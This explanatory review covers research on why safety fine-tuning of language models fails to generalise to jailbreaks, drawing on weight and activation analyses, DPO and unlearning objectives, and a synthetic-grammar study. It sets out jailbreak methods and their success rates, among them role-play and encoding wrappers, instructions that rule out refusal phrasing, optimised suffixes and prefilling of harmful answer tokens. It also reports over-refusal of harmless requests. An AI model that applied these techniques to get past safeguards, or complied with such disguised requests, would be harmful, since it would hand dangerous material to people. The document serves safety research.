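# Why safety fine-tuning may fail to generalise to jailbreak prompts: evidence from weights and activations

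## What safety fine-tuning changes, and what a jailbreak is

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of a passage, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Its training text contains a lot of material that its developer does not want it to pass on, such as instructions for making weapons. Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes the model refuse requests for such material while still answering harmless ones.

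A safety fine-tuned model usually refuses a harmful request that is stated plainly, but it often complies when the user puts the same request inside a story, translates it, or adds rules about how the answer must begin. To find out why, researchers have examined the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, which are the numbers the model computes with those weights when it reads a prompt.

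### From raw text to refusals

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides training into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a large body of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from instructions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question where the pre-trained model might continue with more questions. Safety fine-tuning comes last and teaches the model which instructions to decline.

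The stages differ hugely in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training recipe for an open model family. Pre-training used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The supervised stage for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version, used 2.15 million prompts, of which about 110,000, or 5%, concerned safety. In the preference stage that followed, about 27,000 of 260,000 prompts concerned safety. The safety examples were mixed with maths, code and chat rather than kept for a separate third stage, so the difference in weights between the raw model and the finished one reflects all of that training. This makes results on released models harder to interpret than results on models that researchers safety-train themselves.

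Three training objectives recur in this literature. Write x for a harmful prompt, y⁺ for the answer the developer wants (a refusal), y⁻ for the harmful answer, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y. Supervised safety fine-tuning simply raises the probability of the refusal:

minimise −log π(y⁺ | x)

Since the model writes one token at a time, this is a sum with one term for each token of the refusal. Unlearning keeps that term and adds a push away from the harmful answer, with a constant γ that sets how hard the push is:

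minimise −log π(y⁺ | x) + γ log π(y⁻ | x)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, also uses both answers, but measures them against a frozen copy of the model, π₀, from before this stage:

minimise −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step weights a pair of answers by how badly the model misranks it, so a pair already in the right order contributes little. Unlearning has no such weighting,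 and its second term keeps falling as long as the harmful answer gets less likely.

DPO grew out of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There, developers train a separate reward model on human preferences, then train the language model to earn a high reward minus a penalty for straying from π₀. The penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another:

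KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log[P(v) / Q(v)], summed over every possible token v

Suppose the safety-trained model starts its answer with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1, while the model before safety training gave them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The KL divergence between the two models at that token is 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9), or about 1.76. It would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) computes this divergence at each token of an answer to show where safety training changed the model's predictions.

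All of these objectives average over the prompts in a training set, and none has a term for harmfulness itself. The model's response to a prompt unlike any in the set depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### Inside the model

The model turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out what happens in each. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block, which much of the literature calls the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then works on each token's vector by itself:

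MLP(x) = W_out · g(W_in · x)

W_in and W_out are weight matrices, and g is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, another matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function converts the scores into probabilities.

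An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Safety research focuses mostly on the last position of the prompt, because the model computes the first token of its answer there, and a refusal is usually recognisable early in the answer.

### A weight update in numbers

Take one weight matrix, W_IT after instruction tuning and W_ST after safety fine-tuning. The weight update is the difference, ΔW = W_ST − W_IT. For any activation a that reaches the matrix,

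W_ST a = W_IT a + ΔW a

so everything that safety training did to this matrix's handling of a is in the last term. If ΔW a is zero, the matrix treats that input exactly as it did before. (Another matrix may still treat it differently, and the earlier layers have changed too, so the a that arrives need not be the one that used to arrive.)

A two-by-two example shows how a weight update can have a large effect on some inputs and none on others. Suppose ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (3, 4), so it maps an input (a₁, a₂) to (0, 3a₁ + 4a₂). The input (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, maps to (0, 5). The input (0.8, −0.6), which also has length 1 but is perpendicular to the first, maps to (0, 0). The input (1, 0), which lies between the two, maps to (0, 3).

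The singular value decomposition makes this structure explicit for any matrix. It splits the matrix into pairs of an input direction v and an output direction u, each pair with a singular value s that gives the amplification from one to the other:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …

The example needs only one pair, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₁ = (0, 1), with s₁ = 5. The multiples of v₁ form the row space, the input directions that affect the output. The multiples of (0.8, −0.6) form the null space, the inputs that the matrix maps to zero. The multiples of u₁ form the column space, the outputs that the matrix can produce.

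Real updates are less clear-cut than this example. Adding a weak second pair, which maps (0.8, −0.6) to (1, 0) with a singular value of 0.1, changes the rows to (0.08, −0.06) and (3, 4). Strictly speaking, the row space is now the whole plane and the null space contains only the zero vector, but the input (0.8, −0.6) still produces an output of length 0.1, compared with 5 for (0.6, 0.8). Jain and colleagues therefore keep only as many directions as they need to reach 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. In the example, the first direction contributes 25 of the total 25.01, so one is enough. When applied to a real update, "outside the row space" thus describes an activation on which the update has very little effect.

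If a plain harmful request reaches the matrix as (0.6, 0.8) and a disguised version reaches it as (0.8, −0.6), training has moved the first a long way and left the second where it was. Researchers disagree about whether real jailbreaks work this way.

Much of that dispute is about whether a score computed from the activations can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures only ranking, so a score can separate the two groups perfectly even if the model refuses neither.

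### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard definition of a jailbreak. An attacker takes a prompt P that the model refuses and submits a modified version, P′, to get an on-topic answer to P. The wrapper is whatever turns P into P′, such as a story, a translation or a list of added rules. P and P′ form a matched pair. Jailbreaks that work in the same general way, such as those that use role-play, form an attack family.

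The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. It means little unless the reader knows which attack was used, how many attempts were made and how the answers were judged. Qi and colleagues gave a model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge whether each output was harmful. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, sampled 20 answers to every prompt and used a classifier to count those that were not refusals. A rambling but harmless reply counts as a success in the second study but not in the first.

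The number of attempts matters at least as much. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 32 harmful prompts that the developers' own testers had used. It complied with 3% when they asked plainly, 34% when they put the request in a text encoding, and 94% when they used the best combination of techniques. For every prompt, at least one of 28 attacks worked. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, but any single success rate quoted for a current model is subject to the same variation by attack and number of attempts.

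Chang and colleagues gave identical safety training to 75 small models (one billion parameters), which came from 25 pre-training datasets with three random seeds each. They trained each model twice, with the examples in a different order each time. The models tended to refuse the plainest requests and comply under the strongest of 91 attack templates. But when two models came from different pre-training runs on the same data, the same template worked best on both in only 27% of cases. When only the order of the safety training examples differed, the figure was 67%. Most studies of refusal examine the internals of one checkpoint at a time, so a precise account of which template gets past refusal may be partly specific to that checkpoint. Nobody has run the experiment on large models, where it would be very expensive.

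Safety fine-tuning can also increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, reports that the same instruction tuning that lowered attack success also raised over-refusal. Neither rate means much without the other, because a model that refused every prompt would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

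Wei and colleagues proposed two ways in which safety training fails. Both are easy to see in a harmless case, such as a model trained never to reveal how a detective novel ends.

A reader asks a model trained not to reveal endings to complete the sentence "The murderer was". The model has also learned to finish sentences and follow instructions, and doing either here would break the rule about endings. This is a case of competing objectives, in which the prompt forces a choice between the safety training and everything else the model learned to do. Another reader asks for the ending in Welsh, and the model reveals it, because it learned Welsh in pre-training but the developer wrote all the safety training examples in English. This is mismatched generalisation, in which the model's abilities extend to cases that its safety training doesn't cover.

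The evidence in 2023 was behavioural. To test competing objectives, Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal. These worked on 25% of the 32 prompts, while the opposite instructions worked on none, so the effect came from what the instructions said. To test mismatched generalisation, they compared models of different ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not interpret the encoded requests that got harmful answers from GPT-4, so greater ability had created a new vulnerability.

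Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix either problem. A larger model can read more formats, and safety training would have to cover each of them. If the training objective trades safety against other goals, it will still do so in a larger model. This argument seems sound, though it leaves open how much broader safety data might achieve. The most effective attacks combined techniques that exploit both problems. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the division between the two and describes safety training as prone to overfit the patterns in its limited data. However, Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights of the models they attacked, and they acknowledged that they had confirmed their explanation only indirectly.

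### What it would take to generalise

A safety update generalises if refusal depends on a request's harmful meaning, even in forms absent from training, and over-refusal does not rise. In matched pairs, the model should refuse a harmful request about as often in an unfamiliar wrapper as in plain form. It should also still answer harmless requests, wrapped or plain, as often as it did before safety fine-tuning. An update is narrow if it fails either condition.

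The condition on harmless requests is needed because a model can resist a jailbreak by refusing any request in that format. Role-play attacks that succeeded against GPT-4 in 2023 failed almost completely against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, but Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play wrappers, so this resistance does not show that its safety training generalised. Other types of attack still succeeded. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model against harmful role-play, and it had apparently learned to refuse the role-play format itself.

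The definition is hard to apply for two reasons. First, a wrapper tests safety training only if the model can understand the request inside it, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure to answer encoded requests is not evidence about its safety training. Second, "absent from training" is hard to establish when developers keep their data private. Even public data has to be checked for overlap. Chang and colleagues found that some of their benchmark prompts also appeared in the safety data, and had to remove them.

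Researchers have proposed four explanations for why the updates are narrow, and more than one may apply to the same model. Jain and colleagues, drawing on experiments with an artificial grammar and checks on Llama models, argue that ΔW acts on activations like those of plain harmful requests but has little effect on successful jailbreaks, whose activations resemble those of harmless requests. Qi and colleagues argue that safety alignment is shallow, meaning that training changes the model's probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of the answer, so it does little to prevent a harmful answer once a prompt gets the model past those tokens. A third explanation is that the model represents the request inside a jailbreak as harmful, but this representation fails to produce a refusal. The fourth, which develops the idea of mismatched generalisation, is that the training data omits too many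 of the ways people can phrase a harmful request.

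## The view that the weight change responds only to familiar-looking requests

Jain and colleagues attribute successful jailbreaks to the weight update itself, which barely acts on these prompts, so the model answers them much as it would have before safety training.

Testing this view requires the weights from just before and just after safety training, and full control over what counts as harmful and what the training set leaves out. Released models rarely come with both sets of weights and never allow that control, so the researchers built an artificial language and trained small models on it.

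### An artificial language with harmful requests

In this scheme, an instruction consists of an operator, which is the task, and an operand, which is what the task is applied to. In "design a bicycle", "design" is the operator and "bicycle" is the operand. Whether a request is harmful depends on both. Designing a bicycle is harmless, designing a bomb is harmful, and recounting the history of bombs is harmless.

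The operands of the artificial language are strings of 15 to 25 symbols from a probabilistic context-free grammar. This is a tree of rewriting rules: a starting symbol expands at random into several others, each of those expands in turn, and the process ends when only final symbols remain. An operator is a substitution table that replaces each symbol in the vocabulary with another and never gives two symbols the same replacement. Every prompt has two operators f₁ and f₂ and an operand T, and the correct answer is

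O = f₁(f₂(T))

If f₂ replaces p with q, and f₁ replaces q with r, then each p in the operand becomes an r in the answer.

A prompt counts as harmful if both of its operators are harmful for its operand. Jain and colleagues divided the branches at the third level of the grammar into two groups, and whether an operator is harmful can depend on which group the operand comes from. Of the ten operators that appear in safety training, two are harmful with operands from either group, two are always harmless, and six are harmful only with operands from the second group.

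In the artificial language, the model should refuse a harmful prompt by outputting the same "null" token at every position of the answer. This repetition mimics real refusals, which tend to use the same few phrases whatever the request.

To prevent the model from translating symbol by symbol and ignoring the rest of the string, pre-training used four grammars in which the same operator stood for different substitutions. The model therefore had to work out from the context which grammar applied. Safety fine-tuning used only one of the four grammars.

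The models have about three million parameters in six layers and represent each token with 192 numbers. Pre-training and instruction tuning together took 100,000 steps, a little over eight hours on one graphics card. Safety fine-tuning took another 10,000 steps, using supervised training, DPO or unlearning. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was either "medium" (10⁻⁴) or "small" (10⁻⁵).

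### Three simulated jailbreaks

Two of the attacks imitate competing objectives. In the mixed-operator attack, one operator is harmful for the operand and the other is harmless, as in a prompt that asks for both the history and the design of a weapon. In the mixed-operand attack, the string combines material from the two groups of branches, and the operators are harmful for one part and harmless for the other.

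The held-out-operator attack imitates mismatched generalisation. Jain and colleagues omitted two operators from safety training. Each performs the same substitution as one of the ten operators included, so it works like a foreign word for a familiar verb. The attack puts one of the omitted operators into a harmful prompt.

They also ran an attack with no counterpart in ordinary text. It appends one to ten extra vectors to the prompt (more vectors make the attack stronger) and, with full access to the weights, adjusts them by gradient descent until the model gives the forbidden answer.

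The held-out-operator attack is the clearest of these tests because the harmful meaning is unchanged and only the symbol is new. The mixed attacks are harder to interpret because a prompt with one harmful and one harmless operator is neither harmful nor harmless by the definition above, and safety training contains no such prompts. The rules of the artificial language don't settle whether the model should refuse such a prompt, so that judgement rests on an analogy with real jailbreaks.

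### How often the attacks worked

In the appendix, Jain and colleagues score each model on 1,000 prompts of each kind. The last three columns show the scores for following the instruction under attack, which they interpret as attack success rates. All figures are percentages.

| Method and learning rate | Harmless, follows instruction | Harmful, null token | Harmful, follows instruction | Mixed operators | Mixed operands | Held-out operator |
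|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, medium | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Unlearning, small | 99.7 | 99.9 | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| DPO, medium | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| DPO, small | 98.7 | 100.0 | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Supervised, medium | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Supervised, small | 99.7 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |

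After DPO at the medium learning rate, the model refuses almost all plain harmful prompts, but the attacks succeed 31.5%, 97.2% and 96.1% of the time.

The two columns for plain harmful prompts are puzzling. After supervised training at the medium rate, the model scores 99.8% for outputting the null token and 51.6% for following the instruction, on what should be the same kind of prompt. These cannot both be shares of the same outputs, because one position in the answer cannot hold both the null token and the substituted symbol. Jain and colleagues do not explain how both scores can be high, and give only a formula that counts the output tokens that match the target. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that they scored the second column by feeding the model the correct instructed answer token by token and checking each next token. A model that refuses when it generates the whole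 answer might well continue an answer that has already been started.

The ambiguity affects how to read the attack columns, which use the same kind of score. If plain requests score 51.6% after supervised training, the 88.1% for mixed operators is a rise of only 36.5 points. The formula also counts tokens, so 97.2% may be a share of answer tokens rather than of requests. The broad result holds either way, because the gap for DPO at the medium rate is very large, with 11.8% on plain requests and more than 96% on two of the attacks.

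Another pattern in the table supports the view. Raising the learning rate for DPO cuts the score on plain harmful prompts from 40.7% to 11.8%, and the score under the mixed-operator attack from 56.1% to 31.5%. But the other two attacks become slightly more successful, going from 93.5% to 97.2% and from 93.6% to 96.1%. Unlearning shows the same pattern. Stronger training made the model much better at refusing the kind of prompt it had seen in training, but gave no extra protection against the two most successful attacks.

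### From clusters to the weight update

The explanation that Jain and colleagues offer for these failures rests on five observations. They begin with the activations. After safety fine-tuning, harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters, and the separation is largest in the later layers. To measure it, they take the mean activation μ_S of the harmless ("safe") prompts at a layer and the mean μ_U of the harmful ("unsafe") ones, and give each prompt x with activation a(x) the score

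τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖

A prompt's score is its distance to the harmful mean minus its distance to the harmless mean. A prompt at distance 2 from the harmful mean and 5 from the harmless mean scores −3, and one at distances 6 and 1 scores +5. Training methods that make models refuse more reliably give a larger gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful cluster also changes shape. In the last layer of the DPO model, a single direction accounts for about 62% of its spread, compared with 12% for the harmless cluster, whose shape hardly changes.

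The next observation concerns the outputs of the update. Jain and colleagues take W_in, the first matrix of the feed-forward block, in the last two layers, and compute ΔW for it. They then ask whether the output directions of ΔW are ones that the old matrix W_IT could already produce. Let P be the projection onto the column space of W_IT. For each output direction u_i of ΔW, they measure the angle θ_i between u_i and its projection Pu_i. Since u_i has length 1,

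sin θ_i = ‖u_i − Pu_i‖

which is the length of the part of u_i that the old matrix could not produce. That part lies in the null space of W_ITᵀ, the set of output directions perpendicular to everything in the column space. The values are large, and larger than for a control model that received ordinary instruction training in place of safety training. The control matters, because W_in has four times as many outputs as inputs, so even a random direction would lie mostly outside the column space. The update thus writes something into the activations that the old weights could not, and later computation could use it as a signal to refuse.

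That leaves the question of which inputs produce the signal. For an activation a of length 1 at the last position of the prompt, the response along the i-th input direction of ΔW is

σ_i v_i·a

where σ_i is the singular value. The total effect of the update on a follows from these responses, since ‖ΔWa‖² is the sum of their squares. Harmful prompts respond strongly along the top few directions, and harmless prompts hardly respond at all. The difference grows in the course of training: at successive checkpoints between 100 and 10,000 steps, the response to harmful prompts rises along the top direction while the response to harmless ones stays low. (These are averages of signed numbers, in which positive and negative responses could cancel. The appendix also plots ΔWa itself for single randomly chosen prompts, with the same ranking.)

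The arithmetic of gradient descent makes such specialisation unsurprising. Suppose a training prompt reaches a matrix W as activation a, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the matrix's output is δ. A step of size η then changes W by −ηδaᵀ. If a different prompt reaches the matrix as activation b, the step changes its output by

−ηδ(a·b)

so the effect on the new prompt is proportional to its overlap with the old one. Over many steps these terms add up. Harmless prompts that the model already answers correctly have a δ close to zero and contribute little, while plain harmful prompts, which the model has to learn to refuse, contribute most of the change. The optimiser in these experiments, Adam, rescales the step for each weight separately, and the activations themselves shift during training, so this holds only roughly. Still, it gives a reason to expect an update to act most on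 prompts whose activations resemble those of its training examples.

### A rank-one example

Take the simplest possible update, with a single input direction v, a single output direction u and singular value 5:

ΔW = 5uvᵀ

Assume the old weights produce nothing along u, in line with the result on output directions, and that the model refuses whenever the output along u exceeds 2. A plain harmful request produces an activation of length 1 with a component of 0.9 along v. The update adds 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 along u, so the model refuses. A wrapped version of the same request has a component of only 0.1, so the update adds 0.5 and the model complies. For a harmless request with a component of 0.02, the update adds 0.1.

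The wrapper leaves the request's meaning intact. An activation of length 1 with a component of 0.1 along v has a length of about 0.995 in the other directions combined, so the model has ample room to represent that the request concerns a weapon, but the update does not respond to those directions.

The update also acts on the wrapped request, producing a response five times as large as for the harmless one. Multiplying ΔW by 4 would bring the wrapped request up to the threshold and leave the harmless one at 0.4. If the harmless request also had a component of 0.1 along v, no multiplier could separate the two. An update can therefore fail on a jailbreak because it is too weak, or because the jailbreak and the harmless request have the same component along v. Scaling up the update would help only in the first case.

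### Sensitivity, and where the attacks land

Jain and colleagues also measured how sensitive the models are to small changes in the input. Let f(x) be the score that the model gives to its most likely next token. The local Lipschitzness at x is

Lip(x) = ‖∇ₓf(x)‖

which is the steepest rate at which a small nudge to the input vectors can change that score. Safety fine-tuning lowers it for harmful prompts and raises it for harmless ones. The drop is largest for DPO and unlearning. Jain and colleagues attribute it to the sameness of refusals: if the right answer is the null token whatever the prompt contains, the output has little reason to vary with the input.

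They infer that attacks should be harder to construct against the models with the larger drop in sensitivity. Their table supports this for the mixed-operator attack, which scores 88.1% after supervised training but 31.5% after DPO and 27.1% after unlearning, all at the medium rate. The other two attacks score 100% after supervised training and still score 96% to 99% after DPO and unlearning. Low sensitivity around a plain harmful prompt protects against small changes to that prompt, but a jailbreak wrapper may be a large change.

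Jain and colleagues repeated all of these measurements on the jailbreaks. The attacks that succeed most often have activations close to the harmless cluster, and ΔW affects them about as little as it affects harmless prompts. The mixed-operator attack, which succeeds least, stays further from the harmless cluster. For the attack with optimised vectors, the gap between attacked and harmless prompts shrinks step by step as the number of vectors rises from one to ten. The jailbreaks also move towards the harmless prompts in sensitivity, although the two distributions do not merge completely, according to the appendix.

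On this view, a plain harmful request triggers the update, which pushes the activation in a new direction, and the model refuses. The more successful an attack is, the less the update moves the activation. This explains how a model can refuse nearly every plain harmful request and still fail to refuse one after a trivial change of symbol.

### Does the resemblance cause the compliance?

In their main analysis of jailbreaks, Jain and colleagues considered only the attacks that succeeded. In their appendix, however, they describe using all 1,000 prompts in each set, and they do not reconcile the two statements. If they did select on success, the resemblance to harmless prompts may result from compliance rather than cause it.

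The measurements come from the last two layers of a six-layer model, at or just after the position where the model computes the first token of its answer. By that stage the activation has to carry information about the next token, which is the null token for a refused prompt and a substituted symbol for any other prompt. In a successful attack, the model is by definition about to output a substituted symbol, so its late activations would look like those of harmless prompts whatever had gone wrong earlier. If the model detected a harmful prompt in its second layer but a later step failed to turn this into a refusal, the activations in the fifth and sixth layers would still be near the harmless cluster, and ΔW would still respond weakly to them.

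The graded results have the same problem. The vectors are optimised to make the model produce the instructed answer, and they do this better as more are added. Harmless prompts also have late activations that produce instructed answers, so we would expect a steady drift towards the harmless cluster under almost any explanation of how the attack works.

Two kinds of experiment could give stronger evidence. One would compare successful and failed attempts of the same type to see whether an internal score predicts the outcome of each attempt. The other would move a successful jailbreak's activation along v before it reaches ΔW, to see whether the model starts to refuse. If it did, ΔW's weak response to the jailbreak would be a cause of the model's compliance.

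### Scaling the update

Jain and colleagues did run one kind of intervention, on the weights. They formed models with

W = W_IT + αΔW

so that α = 0 gives the model before safety training and α = 1 the model after it, and they tried values up to 1.5. As α rises, the harmful and harmless clusters move further apart. This is good evidence that the update itself produces the clusters.

For the models with supervised safety training, raising α above 1 made jailbreaks less successful and left performance on harmless prompts almost unchanged. ΔW must therefore have some effect on attacked prompts, because if it had none, multiplying it by 1.5 would change nothing. It must also affect at least some attacked prompts differently from harmless ones, since otherwise any multiplier large enough to make the model refuse the first would make it refuse the second as well. So for at least some attacks, the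 update pointed in a useful direction but was too weak. In terms of the rank-one example, these attacks must resemble the wrapped request, with a component of 0.1, rather than the harmless one, with 0.02.

The same scaling did not bring this improvement for DPO and unlearning, the methods that separate plain harmful prompts from harmless ones most sharply. These methods fit the original account better, because any prompt that still gets past the update produces a response too close to that of a harmless prompt for scaling to help. Jain and colleagues also added updates from one method to models trained with another and found that an update from a stronger method such as unlearning could make a model with supervised safety training more resistant.

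This reading is somewhat uncertain because α scales the update across the whole model. Raising α in the early layers changes the activations that reach the later ones, so an attack might fail at α = 1.5 because it reaches the last layer in a different form, and not because the last layer's own ΔW has grown. Even then, the update as a whole would be acting on the attack. The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the view, in which safety fine-tuning acts much more strongly on familiar-looking harmful requests than on disguised ones, by an amount that depends on the training method.

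### The check on Llama

In slides for NeurIPS, Jain and colleagues describe the controlled setting as a way to "generate plausible hypotheses" and say they verified some of their claims on Llama models. For the Llama tests, they wrote about 50 prompts by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 500 harmless and 500 harmful ones, each a simple pairing of an operator and an operand. They compared the pretrained Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B models with their chat versions.

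Several results carry over. Harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters in the chat models but not in Llama-2 7B before chat training, which suggests that the clusters reflect more than a difference in topic. The output directions of ΔW lie largely outside the column space of the old weights. Chat training also changes the space that the activations occupy, more so for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and this gap widens in deeper layers.

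Jain and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their comparison. Meta did not release a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning but no safety training, so the researchers had to subtract the pretrained weights from the chat weights. The resulting ΔW mixes instruction tuning with safety training, and output directions that the pretrained weights could not produce might come from either. The prompts are also easier than those in the artificial language. Several of the harmful examples use verbs such as "hijack", "steal" and "poison", which make the harm clear even without the operand.

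A larger gap is that these checks cover only plain prompts. They support the claims that training separates harmful from harmless requests and that the update writes in new directions. But the evidence that ΔW responds little to successful jailbreaks comes from the three-million-parameter models.

### What pre-training contributes

Jain and colleagues kept pre-training fixed and varied the method of safety fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) varied pre-training and kept the fine-tuning method fixed, again with small models and artificial tasks. Their results suggest that how precisely an update affects its target depends partly on how the model was organised before safety training began.

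In their first task, Bruijns and colleagues trained two-layer models to copy a symbol from a string. Each prompt shows four strings of five symbols, each with an answer, then a fifth string without one. The answer is always the first symbol of the string in some prompts and always the last in others, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples. A balanced training schedule mixed the two rules equally throughout, while an imbalanced schedule started with 90% of prompts following one rule and moved gradually to an equal mix. All 100 models on the imbalanced schedule learned both rules well enough to handle new prompts, compared with 22 of 100 on the balanced schedule.

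They then took only the models that had learned both rules and fine-tuned each to output a refusal token for one rule and keep answering for the other. Models from both schedules learned to refuse the right prompts, but those from the balanced schedule also refused many prompts they should have answered, especially early in fine-tuning. Models from the imbalanced schedule rarely did this.

To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second layer's attention block with its average, which removes whatever that block computes about a particular prompt. In the balanced models, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copying the first symbol and 42.9% on copying the last. In the imbalanced models, it fell to 2.06% on copying the first symbol but was still 99.1% on copying the last. The balanced models were using one shared pathway for both rules, while the imbalanced models had largely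 separate ones. They then copied activations between matched prompts in the fine-tuned models and found that refusal ran mainly through the components that had already contributed most to telling the rules apart.

The overlap term a·b accounts for this. If prompts for the two rules produce similar activations at a matrix, an update that makes the model refuse one will also affect the other, and the model over-refuses. If the activations differ, the update can affect one without affecting the other. By the same arithmetic, an update would fail to affect a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. A model that represents different requests with distinct activations is therefore less likely to over-refuse, but if it also separates the plain and wrapped forms of the same request, it could be more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Bruijns and colleagues did not test disguised versions of the refused task,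 so this remains a conjecture.

Their second experiment is more relevant to hidden failures. The models learned to write short profiles of people that followed rules, such as that anyone called Bob must be a builder. Some of the pre-training profiles broke these rules. Their share rose from 5% to 80% on the imbalanced schedule and stayed at 40% on the balanced one. Fine-tuning then used only profiles that obeyed the rules.

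When Bruijns and colleagues let the fine-tuned models write freely, rule-breaking fell almost to zero under both schedules. They then used 250 prompts that each triggered a particular rule and stopped just before the word it governed, such as the word for Bob's job. On these prompts, the balanced models gave noticeably more probability to rule-breaking completions than the models trained on the other schedule did. This shows that clean behaviour on ordinary samples is weak evidence that a model has learned a rule. It does not show that fine-tuning fails on unfamiliar forms, because the targeted prompts were plain, undisguised sentences.

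In these small models, the same fine-tuning data can produce updates that differ in precision, depending on the order of the pre-training data. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that the most effective jailbreak template usually differed between models from different pre-training runs. Bruijns and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far the effect extends to larger models, which have to learn many tasks at once.

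## The view that training changes only the first few tokens of the answer

While Jain and colleagues study which prompts the weight update acts on, Qi and colleagues argue that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of the answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Their 2024 experiments use older 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Gemma models, but later work has found the same weakness in newer ones.

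### Refusal as an opening phrase

These models almost always began their refusals with the same few phrases. On the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the chat version of Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of a refusal opening on base models, which have had pre-training but no safety training. They wrote a refusal phrase at the start of each answer and let the model continue. Without the phrase, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%. The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Shorter phrases had less effect, with "I apologize" alone reducing Llama-2's rate to 14.4%.

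In ordinary text, people who begin by declining rarely go on to comply, and a base model learns this pattern during pre-training. Safety training therefore only needs to make a refusal phrase likely at the start of the answer, because the model already tends to continue such a phrase with a refusal.

### Where the trained model differs from the base model

To test whether training uses this shortcut, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the same 330 instructions. They fed these answers token by token to each chat model and its base model, and computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every position. In both families, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

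In an invented example, a base model gives probability 0.9 to the first token of a harmful answer, and 0.8 to the rest of the answer once that token is in place. The whole answer therefore has probability 0.72. Safety training then lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged. The whole answer now has probability 0.0008, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But an attacker who can supply the first token still gets the rest with probability 0.8.

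Attackers can do this, a technique called prefilling, whenever they control the start of the model's answer, as anyone running an open-weight model does. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and in 57.0% when 40 were. Later models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 harmful tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several model families, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but after 100 tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time.

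Qi and colleagues extend the explanation to two other attacks. In an optimised-suffix attack, a program searches for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of the prompt, makes an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" as likely as possible. Optimising only the opening is enough if safety training has left the rest of the answer unprotected. Repeated sampling at unusual settings also works, because the model eventually produces an answer that doesn't open with its usual refusal.

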